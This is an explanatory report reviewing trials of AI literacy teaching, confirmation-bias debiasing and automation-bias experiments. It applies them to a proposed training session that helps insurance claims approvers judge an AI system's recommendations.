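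These results could easily reflect a general aversion to ChatGPT that made students accept less of what it said, right or wrong. Puppart and Aru doubt this because such an aversion should also have reduced over-reliance. But over-reliance was 7 points lower among students who read the text, and the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

Across both groups, students rejected a wrong solution 69 times but then found the right answer in only 22 of those cases. The puzzles came from a competition for younger pupils but were still too hard for many of the students. Similarly, a claims handler who correctly distrusts a refusal still has to work out what the policy covers, and training in AI literacy won't teach them that.

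### Short lessons that name a specific risk

Puppart and Aru describe two earlier trials of short texts that had better results. In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chiang and Yin warned people that a machine learning model performs worse on data unlike the data it learned from, and the warning significantly reduced over-reliance. Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a five-minute text on AI literacy reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. If that result holds up, reading alone can improve people's ability to tell good AI advice from bad, which the Estonian text failed to do.

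Both trials used simulated AI systems rather than a commercial chatbot. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust the two differently. This is possible because students who use ChatGPT every week already have a settled opinion of it, and four minutes of reading is little compared with hundreds of conversations that seemed to go well. People using an unfamiliar system for the first time have only the text to judge it by.

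The content may also matter. Chiang and Yin's warning identified a situation in which the model was likely to fail. Much of the Estonian text described faults that could appear in any answer, and it correctly described ChatGPT's errors as unpredictable. Students who believe that any answer could be wrong, but don't know which, can only become more suspicious of all of them.

A larger trial of health lessons gives some support to this reading. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* recruited 619 Australian adults without a university education who had recently used ChatGPT. Some watched a short animation about asking it health questions, some saw images with the same purpose, and a control group saw neither. Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT low-risk questions and questions that would normally need a clinician to interpret the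 answer.

A brief lesson made people more selective about when to use AI. On a scale of 1 to 5, the intention to ask the riskier questions averaged 3.12 in the control group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. The lessons did not change people's willingness to ask the low-risk questions.

It also reduced their trust in ChatGPT's responses in general. Participants did not judge any right or wrong responses in the trial, so the results don't show whether lower trust would have helped. The skill these lessons taught is useful to the insurer's clerks, who choose what to ask an LLM, but much less useful to its approvers.

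### A two-hour workshop with practice

The clearest evidence for teaching that includes practice comes from a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop began with how LLMs write text and why a fluent answer can be incomplete or wrong. The class then discussed faults in examples of LLM output.

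Pupils spent the rest of the workshop practising in small groups. Each group received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, and tried it. They then judged the answer and, if needed, rewrote the prompt or asked a further question. Predicting first is useful because a pupil who has said the prompt will work finds out straight away if it doesn't.

Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, on subjects the workshop had not covered. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The researchers had secretly left important information out of half of the prompts, so that the chatbot would probably give a vague or incomplete answer.

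When pupils used one of these poor prompts, those who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also less likely to accept a poor prompt in the first place (51.5% versus 66.7%). They accepted good prompts only slightly less often (74.4% versus 79.2%), a difference that could be due to chance. This is a much better result than in Estonia, where students who read the text became warier of correct answers.

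The workshop also seems to have reduced the harm when pupils distrusted a good prompt. In the comparison group, pupils scored about 4 points out of 20 lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they kept it. Pupils from the workshop showed no such drop. They had practised rewriting prompts and presumably knew better what a prompt needs to contain.

These results are encouraging, but several things weaken them. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than assigning individual pupils at random. The workshop classes may already have been better at science, and nobody tested that beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and those who took it may have been more conscientious. The final scores were also close, at 11.4 out of 20 with the workshop and 10.3 without.

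Clerc and colleagues also calculated a standard measure of how well the pupils told good prompts from poor ones. The workshop group scored higher (0.53 compared with 0.28), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). They suspect that the workshop mainly taught pupils to act on a problem once they had noticed it. For an employer, that would still be worth paying for, because a handler who notices that a refusal looks odd and approves it anyway has not helped the claimant.

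Telling good prompts from poor ones is also a different skill from telling right answers from wrong ones. The study's closest measure of the second skill was whether pupils thought the chatbot's answer was correct. The workshop significantly changed these judgements, making them depend more on whether the prompt was good enough to produce a decent answer. This is indirect evidence that the workshop helped pupils tell good outputs from bad ones, and probably the best evidence available from any trial of AI literacy teaching that includes practice.

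### Trials with business employees

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have taught AI literacy to a random half of a group of business employees and then counted how many wrong and right AI outputs each half accepted. Many workplace trials of generative AI exist, but the review *AI and jobs* (2025) explains that they usually compare workers who are encouraged to use it with workers who have no access to it. These comparisons can help a company decide whether to buy the software, but they don't test the effect of teaching AI literacy.

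The best-known exception is a 2023 experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some received GPT-4, some received GPT-4 with a short training in how to use it, and some worked without it. On one task, a business problem where GPT-4 tended to mislead people, the consultants who had it did worse than those who didn't, and the training did not prevent this. The training was mainly about writing better prompts, so the experiment is a poor test of courses on catching errors, but its result should concern employers whose AI training consists of prompting tips.

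*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a later trial with 573 consultants at the same firm. Some were given both access to ChatGPT and training in using it for data science tasks outside their skills, which ChatGPT could not solve on its own. They scored higher than the other consultants on all three tasks, but the trial cannot separate the effect of the training from that of access. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, they did no better than the others. There was no sign that they had learned the subject, which is a problem if the same people have to check such work for errors.

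Other trials measured AI literacy without teaching it. Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, randomly gave AI access to some of 673 final-year IT apprentices at German vocational schools. On tasks beyond their training, access raised productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points. The gains were generally larger among apprentices with above-average AI literacy. Those apprentices probably differ from their classmates in other ways too, such as how much they enjoy computers, so the result may support teaching AI literacy but doesn't show that a course would increase the gains.

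Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, reach a similar result with 179 university students, whom they treat as stand-ins for early-career workers. The students spent three days teaching themselves about LLMs, using either ChatGPT or conventional materials. Those who were good at questioning an LLM and verifying its output gained the most from ChatGPT, while the others gained little or did worse. Anand and Idan recommend that companies give staff short training in these skills, which is reasonable, but their experiment did not test such training.

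The lack of business trials is odd, given how much companies spend on this training and how easily they could delay the course for half the staff. The insurer has to extrapolate from trials with physicians, students and schoolchildren. Its handlers know their subject better than the pupils did, which should help them spot errors. But they also work through hundreds of similar files, and the system is right on most of them. No trial of literacy teaching has reproduced those conditions.

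### Does practice do more than explanation?

Many trainers think that explaining AI changes how much people trust it overall, while practice teaches them to tell good output from bad. The results from the Estonian text and the French workshop fit this view well. The table shows how far the main trials could have tested it.

| Trial | Time | Practice | Comparison | Acceptance of wrong and right AI output |
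|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of 44 trained physicians | 20 hours | Yes | No untrained group | Inferred from diagnosis scores |
| Puppart and Aru | 4 minutes | No | Random, opening of the text only | Counted both |
| Health lessons | Brief | No | Random, no lesson | Neither; asked about trust and intentions |
| Clerc and colleagues | 2 hours | Yes | Other classes, no workshop | Judgements of answers, and acceptance of prompts |

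None of these trials compared explanation with practice. The French pupils had both, and their workshop lasted nearly 30 times as long as the Estonian students spent reading. The pupils were also younger, worked on different problems and could question the chatbot. Any of these differences could explain why they did better. To compare the two teaching methods, a trial would have to give one group two hours of explanation and another two hours of practice, then test both on the same outputs.

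However, Morrill and Noetel's text reduced both kinds of mistake without any practice, and the physicians in Pakistan had practised evaluating LLM output, yet wrong recommendations still lowered their scores by 14 points. General practice in being critical may not be enough, particularly if people rarely find out which of their judgements were wrong.

There is better evidence that changing what people believe about AI does not necessarily change how they use it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), short videos changed how much people believed LLMs could have intentions or remember things, but a follow-up with 604 people found only "nuanced effects" on their reliance on LLM answers. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), American adults who played the part of a model in training afterwards rated their own AI literacy at 55.2, compared with 51.4 in a control group. But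 the trial studied resistance to persuasion, not catching mistakes, and self-ratings are a poor guide to how well people catch mistakes. The French pupils' reported familiarity with AI and trust in it were unrelated to their scores (a correlation of 0.01). In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), human resources managers who rated their AI literacy highly understood less of a recruitment system's output than those who rated it lower.

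The trainers' view is plausible but has little evidence behind it. There is stronger evidence against relying on a general explanation than for any particular kind of practice. One small trial found that a general explanation made people reject more right answers, and no trial with a commercial chatbot has shown that it helps people catch wrong ones.

On this evidence, the insurer should keep the explanation short, base it on its own systems' recorded errors, and spend most of the course on practice.

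## Training people to reduce confirmation bias

Debiasing training is teaching and practice meant to reduce a cognitive bias. Researchers in this field have given some people an explanation and others practice, then tested both groups in the same way. AI literacy trials lack this comparison. For confirmation bias, practice worked better than explanation. The exercises also let people see the bias in their own answers, which few people will do from a definition.

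### Wason's number task

The task in Wason's (1960) *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* is a good opening exercise and needs only pen and paper. Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that the sequence followed a simple rule. To discover the rule, they proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set followed it. They announced the rule when they felt sure.

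A typical first guess is "even numbers rising by two". The trainee tries 8, 10, 12, then 50, 52, 54, and learns each time that the numbers fit the rule. After a few more of these tests, the trainee announces the guess as the rule, but it is wrong. The real rule is any three numbers in increasing order.

| Numbers proposed | Answer if the guess were right | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Yes | Yes |
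| 50, 52, 54 | Yes | Yes |
| 3, 5, 7 | No | Yes |
| 1, 2, 10 | No | Yes |
| 6, 4, 2 | No | No |

Only 3, 5, 7 and 1, 2, 10 show that the guess is wrong. The first two sets would get a yes under either rule, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and they don't support the guess over the real rule. Proposing 6, 4, 2 was a fair test because a yes would have ruled out the guess, but the answer is no under both rules, so it doesn't reveal this error.

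Of Wason's 29 participants, 6 found the rule without announcing a wrong one first. Another 13 announced one wrong rule, 9 announced two or more, and one person never reached a conclusion.

The task is rigged, and the trainer should admit it afterwards. Wason chose a rule so general that nearly every natural guess would be too narrow, and people cannot discover this by testing examples that fit their guess, because those examples all fit the rule too. Such tests can reveal a guess that is too broad, because the trainer will answer no to some of the examples. Outside the laboratory, it is often reasonable to start with examples that fit, but people go wrong when they never try anything else.

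Finally, trainees review their own lists and mark each set F if it fitted the guess they had in mind or B if it broke that guess. Someone with six Fs and no Bs has written evidence of their own confirmation bias.

Some experimental evidence supports showing people their own bias. In *Drawing Participants Attention to Their Own Biases Reduces Formation of False Memories*, 1,026 people read true and false stories about US politics, and a random group first went through a demonstration of their own bias. That group formed fewer false memories of the stories, especially of those that suited their politics. The effect was somewhat stronger among people who had shown the bias during the demonstration. This is only modest support for the exercise, though, because the study tested false memories of news, which are very different from claims handling.

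### The bias blind spot

Without such a demonstration, most trainees will probably think the lesson is for somebody else. Psychologists call this tendency to see oneself as less biased than other people the bias blind spot. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to people judging others by their actions but themselves by introspection, which reveals what they think but not how they came to think it.

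People also notice bias more readily in algorithms than in themselves. A claims handler might complain that the fraud software is unfair to people who file at night, while also being suspicious of those people and regarding that suspicion as experience.

The blind spot is a poor guide to who needs training. Among the risk analysts and students whom Heerma van Voss and colleagues tested, people's opinions of their own bias were unrelated to how much confirmation bias they showed. The insurer therefore can't identify the staff who need training by asking for volunteers or asking who is biased.

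Earlier research suggested that the bias blind spot makes debiasing training less effective. In this trial, however, people whose blind spot shrank improved no more on confirmation bias than the others did. Trainers therefore don't need to convince handlers of their own bias before starting the exercises.

### Four ingredients

In 1982 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff set out four things that debiasing training can include, and later researchers built their courses around them.

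The trainer can warn people that the bias exists and teach them which way it pushes a judgement. Confirmation bias pushes towards whatever the person already thinks, so it will make one handler too harsh and another too lenient. The insurer therefore cannot correct for it by telling everyone to be a bit more generous.

Personal feedback shows trainees how biased their own answers were, and extended practice gives them more problems, with coaching and strategies for doing better. A slide presentation can easily warn trainees about the bias and describe its direction. Feedback and practice take more preparation, so an employer in a hurry is likely to leave them out.

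### Practice compared with explanation

In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to a 30-minute video or a computer game lasting about an hour. Both covered confirmation bias and two other biases. The video defined each bias, showed acted examples and suggested remedies, but gave no feedback.

In the game, players search for a missing neighbour and make decisions on limited evidence. Some of these decisions can prompt confirmation bias. After each of the three levels, experts explain the biases, and players learn how biased their own decisions were and do practice problems.

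In one type of problem, a cake turned out well even though the baker had replaced three of the usual ingredients, for example using honey instead of sugar. To find out whether the honey was responsible, many people would bake another cake with honey. Players of the game learn to take out the honey and keep everything else the same. Another type of problem concerns rules of the form "if P, then Q". Players learn to look for cases of P without Q, because one such case disproves the rule, while no number of cases of P with Q can prove it. An approver might test the rule "if the system refuses a claim for gradual damage, the damage was gradual" by looking for a claim refused on those grounds when a pipe had burst.

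The table shows how far confirmation bias fell as an effect size, which is the fall relative to how much people's scores vary. By convention, researchers call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Training | Immediately afterwards | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| Video | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The game did better both times, although its effect had shrunk by about half after eight weeks. It taught only three of the six forms of confirmation bias in the test, but players also improved on the other three.

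The video was better than the game at teaching people to recognise and name biases. On a 100-point test of this knowledge, viewers' scores rose from 35 to 69 and players' from 36 to 59. Viewers could therefore name the bias better straight after training, but they still showed more of it than players did. An insurer that used a quiz on definitions to choose between the two might well have picked the video.

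The game's advantage may be partly due to time, since it lasted twice as long as the other training. There was no untrained comparison group, so part of the improvement could come from taking a similar test again. Four of the six researchers had helped to make the game, although an independent party checked the analysis.

Other teams have found a similar pattern. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, reviewed the studies that retested people at least two weeks after training. Games usually beat videos, and in three of the studies the training video did not reduce confirmation bias. The insurer doesn't necessarily have to commission a computer game, because in one study of other biases, a game did no better than a slideshow, and the effect lasted best when the two were combined.

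### Using the lesson on a different problem

People may do better on a test right after a lesson only because they know what the tester wants. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, avoided this problem by presenting the test as ordinary coursework. Students at the business school HEC Paris signed up for free sessions with the same game. In one of their regular courses, a different teacher gave them a business case, and nobody told them it was connected to the game.

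Each student had to decide whether a motor racing team should race on a cold day and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw at a guaranteed cost. The case is modeled on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. One graph plots past engine failures against temperature and looks inconclusive by itself. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the races without a failure. Comparing the graphs shows that the engine is almost certain to fail, but a student who already favors racing can stop at the first graph and miss this evidence.

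The analysis covered 290 students. Of the 108 who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. Early versions of the article said that trained students were 29% less likely to make the inferior choice. The journal's current abstract gives 19%, which agrees with the data:

(72.2 − 58.8) / 72.2 ≈ 19%

The difference is 13 students in every 100, but allowing only for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 25. Most of the trained students still made the wrong choice.

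Students chose their own sessions rather than being assigned at random, and those who happened to play before the case formed the trained group. Keener or more careful students may have signed up for earlier dates. To check for this, Sellier and colleagues looked only at people who played within three days before or after the case, and found a wider gap, at 48% against 73%. This is reassuring, though the comparison involved only 94 people.

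Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07) but not significantly more against it. They seem to have built less of a case for the tempting option without becoming much better at finding objections. The researchers acknowledge that the students may have written their arguments after deciding.

A harder problem for the insurer is that the right answer in this case was also the cautious one, so a course that only made people more likely to say no would have produced the same result. Trained students were less confident in their decisions. Confidence did not statistically explain their choices, but it is a poor measure of caution, so this finding does not rule out caution as the cause. To show that training helped students tell when to race and when not to, the researchers would have needed a second case in which racing was right and the worrying evidence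 was irrelevant.

### Experienced staff

The students in Paris were 28 on average. Heerma van Voss and colleagues tested a more senior group of 71 analysts, who had contributed to a European country's national risk assessment and had nearly 19 years' work experience on average. They also tested 118 master's students.

Everyone took a test, heard a 15-minute lecture on biases and, after a break, worked through the racing case together. They then took a second test with similar questions. The session lasted about 40 minutes, not counting the tests.

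The 56 analysts and 116 students who completed both tests showed less confirmation bias after the session, and the two groups improved by similar amounts. The analysts had started with less of the bias, even on questions outside their field, but after the session they still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions, on average.

Both groups had the training, so the trial cannot show how much they would have improved without it. The researchers gave half the participants the two tests in reverse order, so the improvement can't be due to an easier second test, but it could be due to practice on the first. In one study that Korteling and colleagues reviewed, even people who watched an unrelated video showed less bias on a later test, though they improved less than people who had played a debiasing game.

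The insurer should still send its senior handlers, because the session takes only 40 minutes and nothing in the trial suggests that experience makes it pointless.

### Considering the opposite and listing rivals

The best-known strategy is "consider the opposite", which means asking why one's first judgement could be wrong. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested it in *Considering the Opposite* (1984) with students who held strong views on the death penalty. The students read two studies with conflicting results, and most rated the one that supported their views as better research. Telling students to be objective and unbiased made little difference. Other students were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its methods had produced the opposite result, and they stopped favouring their own side.

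An approver can ask almost the same question about a recommendation: "If the system had recommended payment on this same file, would I have accepted that too?" If the answer is yes, the approver has been relying on the recommendation rather than the evidence.

A second strategy is to list rival explanations, which give a claims handler more to look for than the direct opposite does. If the first explanation is that the damage was gradual, the handler could consider that the pipe may have burst, rain may have come through the roof, or the claimant may be describing a different leak from last year. The direct opposite is only that the damage wasn't gradual. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, found that people who had explained one outcome became less attached to it once they also explained a plausible alternative, even if the alternative was not the direct opposite.

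Intelligence agencies have a more elaborate version called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a grid with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, marks which evidence is inconsistent with which explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. For example, a stained ceiling is consistent with a burst pipe, a slow leak and a leaking roof, so even a striking photograph of it doesn't help the analyst choose between them. A plumber's report of a split pipe is more useful because it counts against the slow leak and the leaking roof.

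Tests of the method have had mixed results, though it is sensible in theory. In a small experiment by Lehner and colleagues (2008), it reduced confirmation bias only among people without experience of intelligence analysis. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. The trained analysts skipped some steps. The evidence that the method reduced their confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. A full grid would also take far too long for a £400 claim, but claims handlers can use the lesson of the stained ceiling without the rest of the method.

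### Whether the training lasts and carries over

Sceptics doubt that this training works outside the classroom. In a 2018 interview quoted in PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that training can at best teach people to reason when something prompts them, and that they don't get those prompts in everyday life. He said that people stop following the rules of reasoning in the heat of an argument.

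Korteling and colleagues found only 12 studies that had retested people two weeks or more after training. None of the retests came later than 12 weeks, and only the study in Paris tested people on a realistic problem unlike the training. The researchers suspect that trainees learn a trick for a certain kind of question without changing how they think, because biases come partly from the way the brain evolved.

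Longer training does not necessarily work better. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, gave Hungarian students three hours of group training on biases other than confirmation bias, such as overconfidence. Korteling and colleagues report that four weeks later, the students showed no lasting improvement on any single bias, and only one of the two courses had improved a combined score.

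The reply to the sceptics rests mainly on the Paris study, where nothing in the case reminded students of the game. Korteling and colleagues dismiss that result as transfer in only about 19% of students, but they misread the figure, which is the relative fall in bad decisions. Students who had trained more than six weeks earlier made the bad decision, to race, slightly more often than those who had trained within the previous 11 days (63% and 57%). The earlier group had only 57 people, too few to show whether the effect was fading.

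*A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* (2024) reports a longer follow-up of a school lesson on causal illusions, in which people believe that one thing causes another when it doesn't. Six months later, the lesson still had an effect on a task that differed from the earlier one in set-up and content.

As the sceptics say, nobody has shown that a short course makes people better thinkers in general, but the insurer only needs its approvers to judge claims better. They make the same kind of decision 1,000 times a week, so a technique that works on claims would be well worth teaching. The insurer also controls the screen where handlers make their decisions, so it can show them the prompts that Kahneman found missing.

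A bigger gap is that the game, the racing case and the analysts' tests did not involve AI advice, so they are indirect evidence for using such training in AI-assisted work. The training may help a handler who has adopted the system's recommendation as a hypothesis and is looking for support, but it may do nothing for one who clicks "accept" without opening the file, because that person isn't testing a hypothesis.

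### A 40-minute session for approvers

This session adapts the exercises to the insurer's claims team. No trial has tested it in this form. It needs a trainer and four closed claims for which the right decision is now known. Trainees work alone and keep their answer sheets, so that nobody has to show their mistakes to colleagues.

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–8 | Trainees do the 2, 4, 6 task, then mark which of their sets fitted their guess and which broke it |
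| 8–12 | The trainer explains confirmation bias and its direction, using the burst-pipe claim |
| 12–32 | Trainees decide four claims, five minutes each, with the answer after each one |
| 32–37 | Trainees count their two kinds of mistake and discuss what they failed to look for |
| 37–40 | Each trainee writes down a recommendation they often see and the evidence that would show it to be wrong |

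For each claim, trainees follow the same steps:

1. Read the summary and the system's recommendation, with the file still closed.
2. Write down one or two things that would show the recommendation to be wrong, and where in the file they would be.
3. Open the file and look for them.
4. Accept the recommendation, reject it, or refer the claim to a colleague, with a one-line reason.
5. Hear the right decision and see the page that settles it.

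The option to refer a claim is included because the film-trivia experiments found that people who have seen an AI answer become reluctant to say they don't know.

The four claims might look like this. (They are invented.)

| Claim and recommendation | What would show it to be wrong | What the file contains | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water damage, £4,800. Refuse: gradual damage | A report or photograph that points to a sudden leak | A plumber's report of a burst pipe | Reject the recommendation and pay |
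| Stolen bicycle, £900, filed at two in the morning by a claimant who sounded vague. Pay | No proof of ownership; signs that the bicycle was unlocked, which the policy excludes | A receipt, a police reference and a photograph of the cut lock | Accept and pay |
| Storm damage to a garden fence, £650. Refuse: fences excluded | A policy that covers fences, or an optional extra that adds them | The current policy, which excludes fences, and no extras | Accept and refuse |
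| Repairs after a kitchen fire, £3,200. Pay | An invoice that predates the fire or that the insurer has already paid | An invoice with the same number as one paid in June | Reject the recommendation and investigate |

The system is right in two of the four cases and wrong in the other two, and each pair contains one payment and one refusal. A trainee who always agrees with the system, always disagrees, always pays or always refuses will therefore get only two right. To get all four, trainees have to read the evidence. The trainer should tell them that the system is wrong far less often at work, because otherwise they may start rejecting good advice.

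Trainees will find the second step hardest. "Anything suspicious" is a poor answer because a handler can find something suspicious in almost any file. The trainer can ask, "Would you see that much more often if the recommendation were wrong?" A plumber's report of a burst pipe passes this test, but a claimant sounding vague on the phone does not.

Trainees also need to know when to stop. In an earlier example, a report contradicting the stated reason turned up in 60% of wrong refusals and 1% of right ones, and 5% of recommendations were wrong. If the handler looks for such a report and the file doesn't contain one, the chance that the refusal is wrong becomes

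(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 2%

The search has more than halved the risk, so the handler can now accept the recommendation for most claims. Refusing a large claim may justify a second test. Without a stopping point, considering the opposite can become looking for an excuse to overrule the system.

At the end, trainees count the wrong recommendations they accepted and, separately, the right ones they rejected. Four claims are far too few to grade anyone, but enough to start a discussion between a handler who accepted the duplicate invoice and one who rejected the bicycle claim.

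The insurer should repeat the session with new claims a week or two later. Korteling and colleagues could compare playing a debiasing game once with playing it twice in four studies, and in three of them people improved more after playing twice. In another study they describe, a second game 7 to 10 days after the first made no immediate difference to confirmation bias, but people who had played twice showed less of it eight weeks later.

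## Practising on AI errors

Staff who have learned to look for evidence against an AI system's recommendations have to keep doing so even though the recommendations are nearly always right. Telling them that the system makes mistakes does little to maintain the habit. Being caught out by a mistake during training seems to help more, but mainly with mistakes of the same kind.

### Why a failure can work when a warning does not

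*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) explains the difference with two feedback loops. Each time an approver accepts a recommendation without opening the file and nothing bad happens, the approver trusts the system a little more and checks a little less. With a reliable system, this can continue for months. A warning given on the first morning becomes less effective because every later shortcut makes it seem exaggerated. A failure lowers trust by much more than a success raises it. In the experiment, it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore the trust that people had lost after a single wrong one.

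In the experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and offered to repair it. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels and flow rates. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey mention in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, that all the students had been told that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it.

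The aid's first diagnosis was wrong for half of the students. The other half saw only correct diagnoses until the end of the session, when the aid gave everybody a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had received only the warning followed this last diagnosis (20%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had already seen a wrong one (5%).

Among students who worked for two hours, those whose aid failed early looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others. The first group kept checking at this rate even as their trust in the aid recovered. An employer that surveys staff about their trust in a system may therefore learn little about how carefully they check it.

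Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, 6 had skipped some of the readings. The other 5 had opened every reading they needed, but 4 of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". If the insurer's software records only that an approver opened the plumber's report, it will count the report as checked even when the approver didn't take in what it said.

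### Each type of failure needs its own practice

Two earlier experiments by the same group in Berlin suggest that the benefit is narrow. In one, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people worked with a similar aid. Those who met false diagnoses during training later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it might fail. The practice did not guarantee that anyone would catch a wrong diagnosis, and about a fifth of all the participants followed one in the test.

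*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports the companion experiment, in which the aid's failures in training were missed alarms. All 24 engineering students were told that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter gave them feedback on which faults they had detected. The analysis covers 23 students.

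In the 100-minute test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault before the system reached a critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. At the next missed alarm, the figures were 22% and 18%, presumably because the first group had now experienced a failure too. A simulation lets staff in a claims department, for example, have that experience before a missed error can harm anyone.

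For the final fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Those who had practised on missed alarms looked at more readings while everything seemed normal, about 19 a minute compared with 14. But once the aid offered a diagnosis, both groups checked only about 60% of the relevant readings. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the data that contradicted it.

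Likewise, practice with wrong advice does not seem to make people more watchful when the aid gives no alert. Bahner and colleagues cite this result from a 2006 paper, apparently on the experiment with false diagnoses. So an insurer that trains approvers only on wrong refusals may not help them catch a duplicate invoice that the software fails to flag. If there is time to practise on only one type of error, wrong recommendations are probably the better choice. In an experiment by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, reported in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did.

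The samples are tiny, since the 80% and 18% appear to be 8 people out of 10 and 2 out of 11. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, but the finding that practice did not help with wrong diagnoses is much less certain, because a study of 23 people could easily miss a useful improvement. Still, covering each type of error takes little more effort than covering one, so the insurer should do so without waiting for better evidence.

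### Does this contradict the 2010 review?

Manzey also co-wrote *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review that concluded training cannot prevent automation bias. Two years later, he and his colleagues suggested that training should take account of the value of experiencing failures.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a fall from 20% to 5% is a large reduction but not prevention. The review also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which is what one would expect from the feedback loops. People who practise with a system that keeps working come to believe that checking is unnecessary.

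The experiments are evidence against the review only if the review's claim is that training makes no difference at all. They are weak evidence for a lasting effect, because the students encountered the failure and took the test on the same day, while an approver has to stay alert for years.

### Feedback and LLMs

The Berlin aid worked with alarms and gauges, while an LLM can argue for its answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from an LLM's track record in conversation. In the first of four experiments, 123 students each discussed five questions about subjects such as physics and probability with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the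 group. Students had read that the model "may not always be correct", and they learned the right answer after each conversation.

On the fifth question, the model argued against each student's answer. It persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had always been right and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. The second figure is high partly because the researchers had picked a question each student felt unsure about.

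Other experiments left out the feedback. In the paper's headline figures, people who got feedback followed an always-right model 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned which model to trust. A general warning to think critically did not make up for never finding out the answer.

However, learning how far to trust an adviser is different from learning to tell its good answers from its bad ones. On the fifth question of the first experiment, the model was about as persuasive when it argued for a false answer (82%) as for a true one (76%). If a claims system is right 95% of the time, this kind of feedback would mostly teach approvers to accept its advice, when they also need to learn which cases are risky.

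### Teaching where a system is strong and weak

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes lessons on when to rely on an AI system. Software looked for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and an LLM described each group in words. In each lesson, the trainee decided a case with the AI's answer on the screen and then learned whether they and the AI were right. The trainee was then shown the group the case belonged to, told how well people and the AI did on that group, and advised whether to rely on the AI for such cases. At the end, trainees repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

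The researchers tested this by asking people whether blurred photographs of roads contained a traffic light. People with the AI but no lessons were right 77.2% of the time, slightly worse than the AI alone. People who took the lessons were right 82.6% of the time. Another group practised with feedback but never saw the wider patterns. They were right 80.4% of the time, which was not reliably better than people who had no lessons. This hints that showing people the patterns helps, although the difference between the two kinds of training could be due to chance.

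The same method did not improve scores with an LLM. People answering multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5 scored 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% with them. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the model was so much better than people at these questions that there was little to gain from ignoring it. Its explanations also sometimes included expressions of uncertainty, which may have been enough to warn people.

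Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, thought the test was partly to blame, because someone can rightly distrust the AI on a question and still not know the answer. They taught 20 people the same descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, but asked them to judge when to use the model. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating its failures.

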